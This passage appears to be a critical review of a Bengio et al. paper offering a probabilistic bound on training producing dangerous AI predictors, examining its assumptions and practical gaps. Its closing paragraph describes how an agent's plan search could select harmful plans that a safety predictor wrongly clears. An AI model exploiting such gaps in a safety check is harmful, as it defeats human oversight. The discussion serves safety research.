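S is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when untrained, randomly initialized predictors are grouped by how well they score on the training objective. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors within a group. If S were one in a trillion and C were a million, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

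This has the same form as Taylor's bound, with random initialization as the base distribution and C as the cap on the density ratio. Unlike Taylor's, this cap applies only among predictors with similar scores. Training can move from terrible predictors to excellent ones, an enormous change in probability, without using up any of C. Greater accuracy therefore doesn't have to weaken the guarantee, which is why Bengio and colleagues claim that safety and accuracy support each other.

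The theorem follows easily from its assumptions, so its value depends nearly entirely on whether C and S are small. The argument for a small S is that serious harm would require many wrong answers that fit together, which is unlikely to happen by chance. The argument for a small C is that training contains no signal that points toward dangerous predictors. Both arguments are plausible, but the paper estimates neither C nor S. S would also be very hard to measure, because nobody could feasibly keep drawing random networks until one happened to be an excellent predictor.

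The paper also has practical gaps. It gives requirements for separating facts from claims but no finished method, and its accuracy results hold only in the limit of unlimited training. It excludes honest mistakes, misuse and the safety of agents that use the predictor.

A trustworthy predictor could still be extremely useful for forecasting and scientific research, and the bounds on density ratios would not limit it to human-level performance. It therefore avoids the dilemma for tasks where a good answer is enough.

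The case is less clear for tasks that require action. An agent could use the predictor to search for plans that look effective and harmless, but the search would favor plans whose harm the predictor underestimates. If the predictor wrongly cleared one harmful plan in a million, a search through a billion harmful plans would find about a thousand that passed. The agent would need to limit how hard it searches or have another way to catch the harmful plans that the predictor missed.
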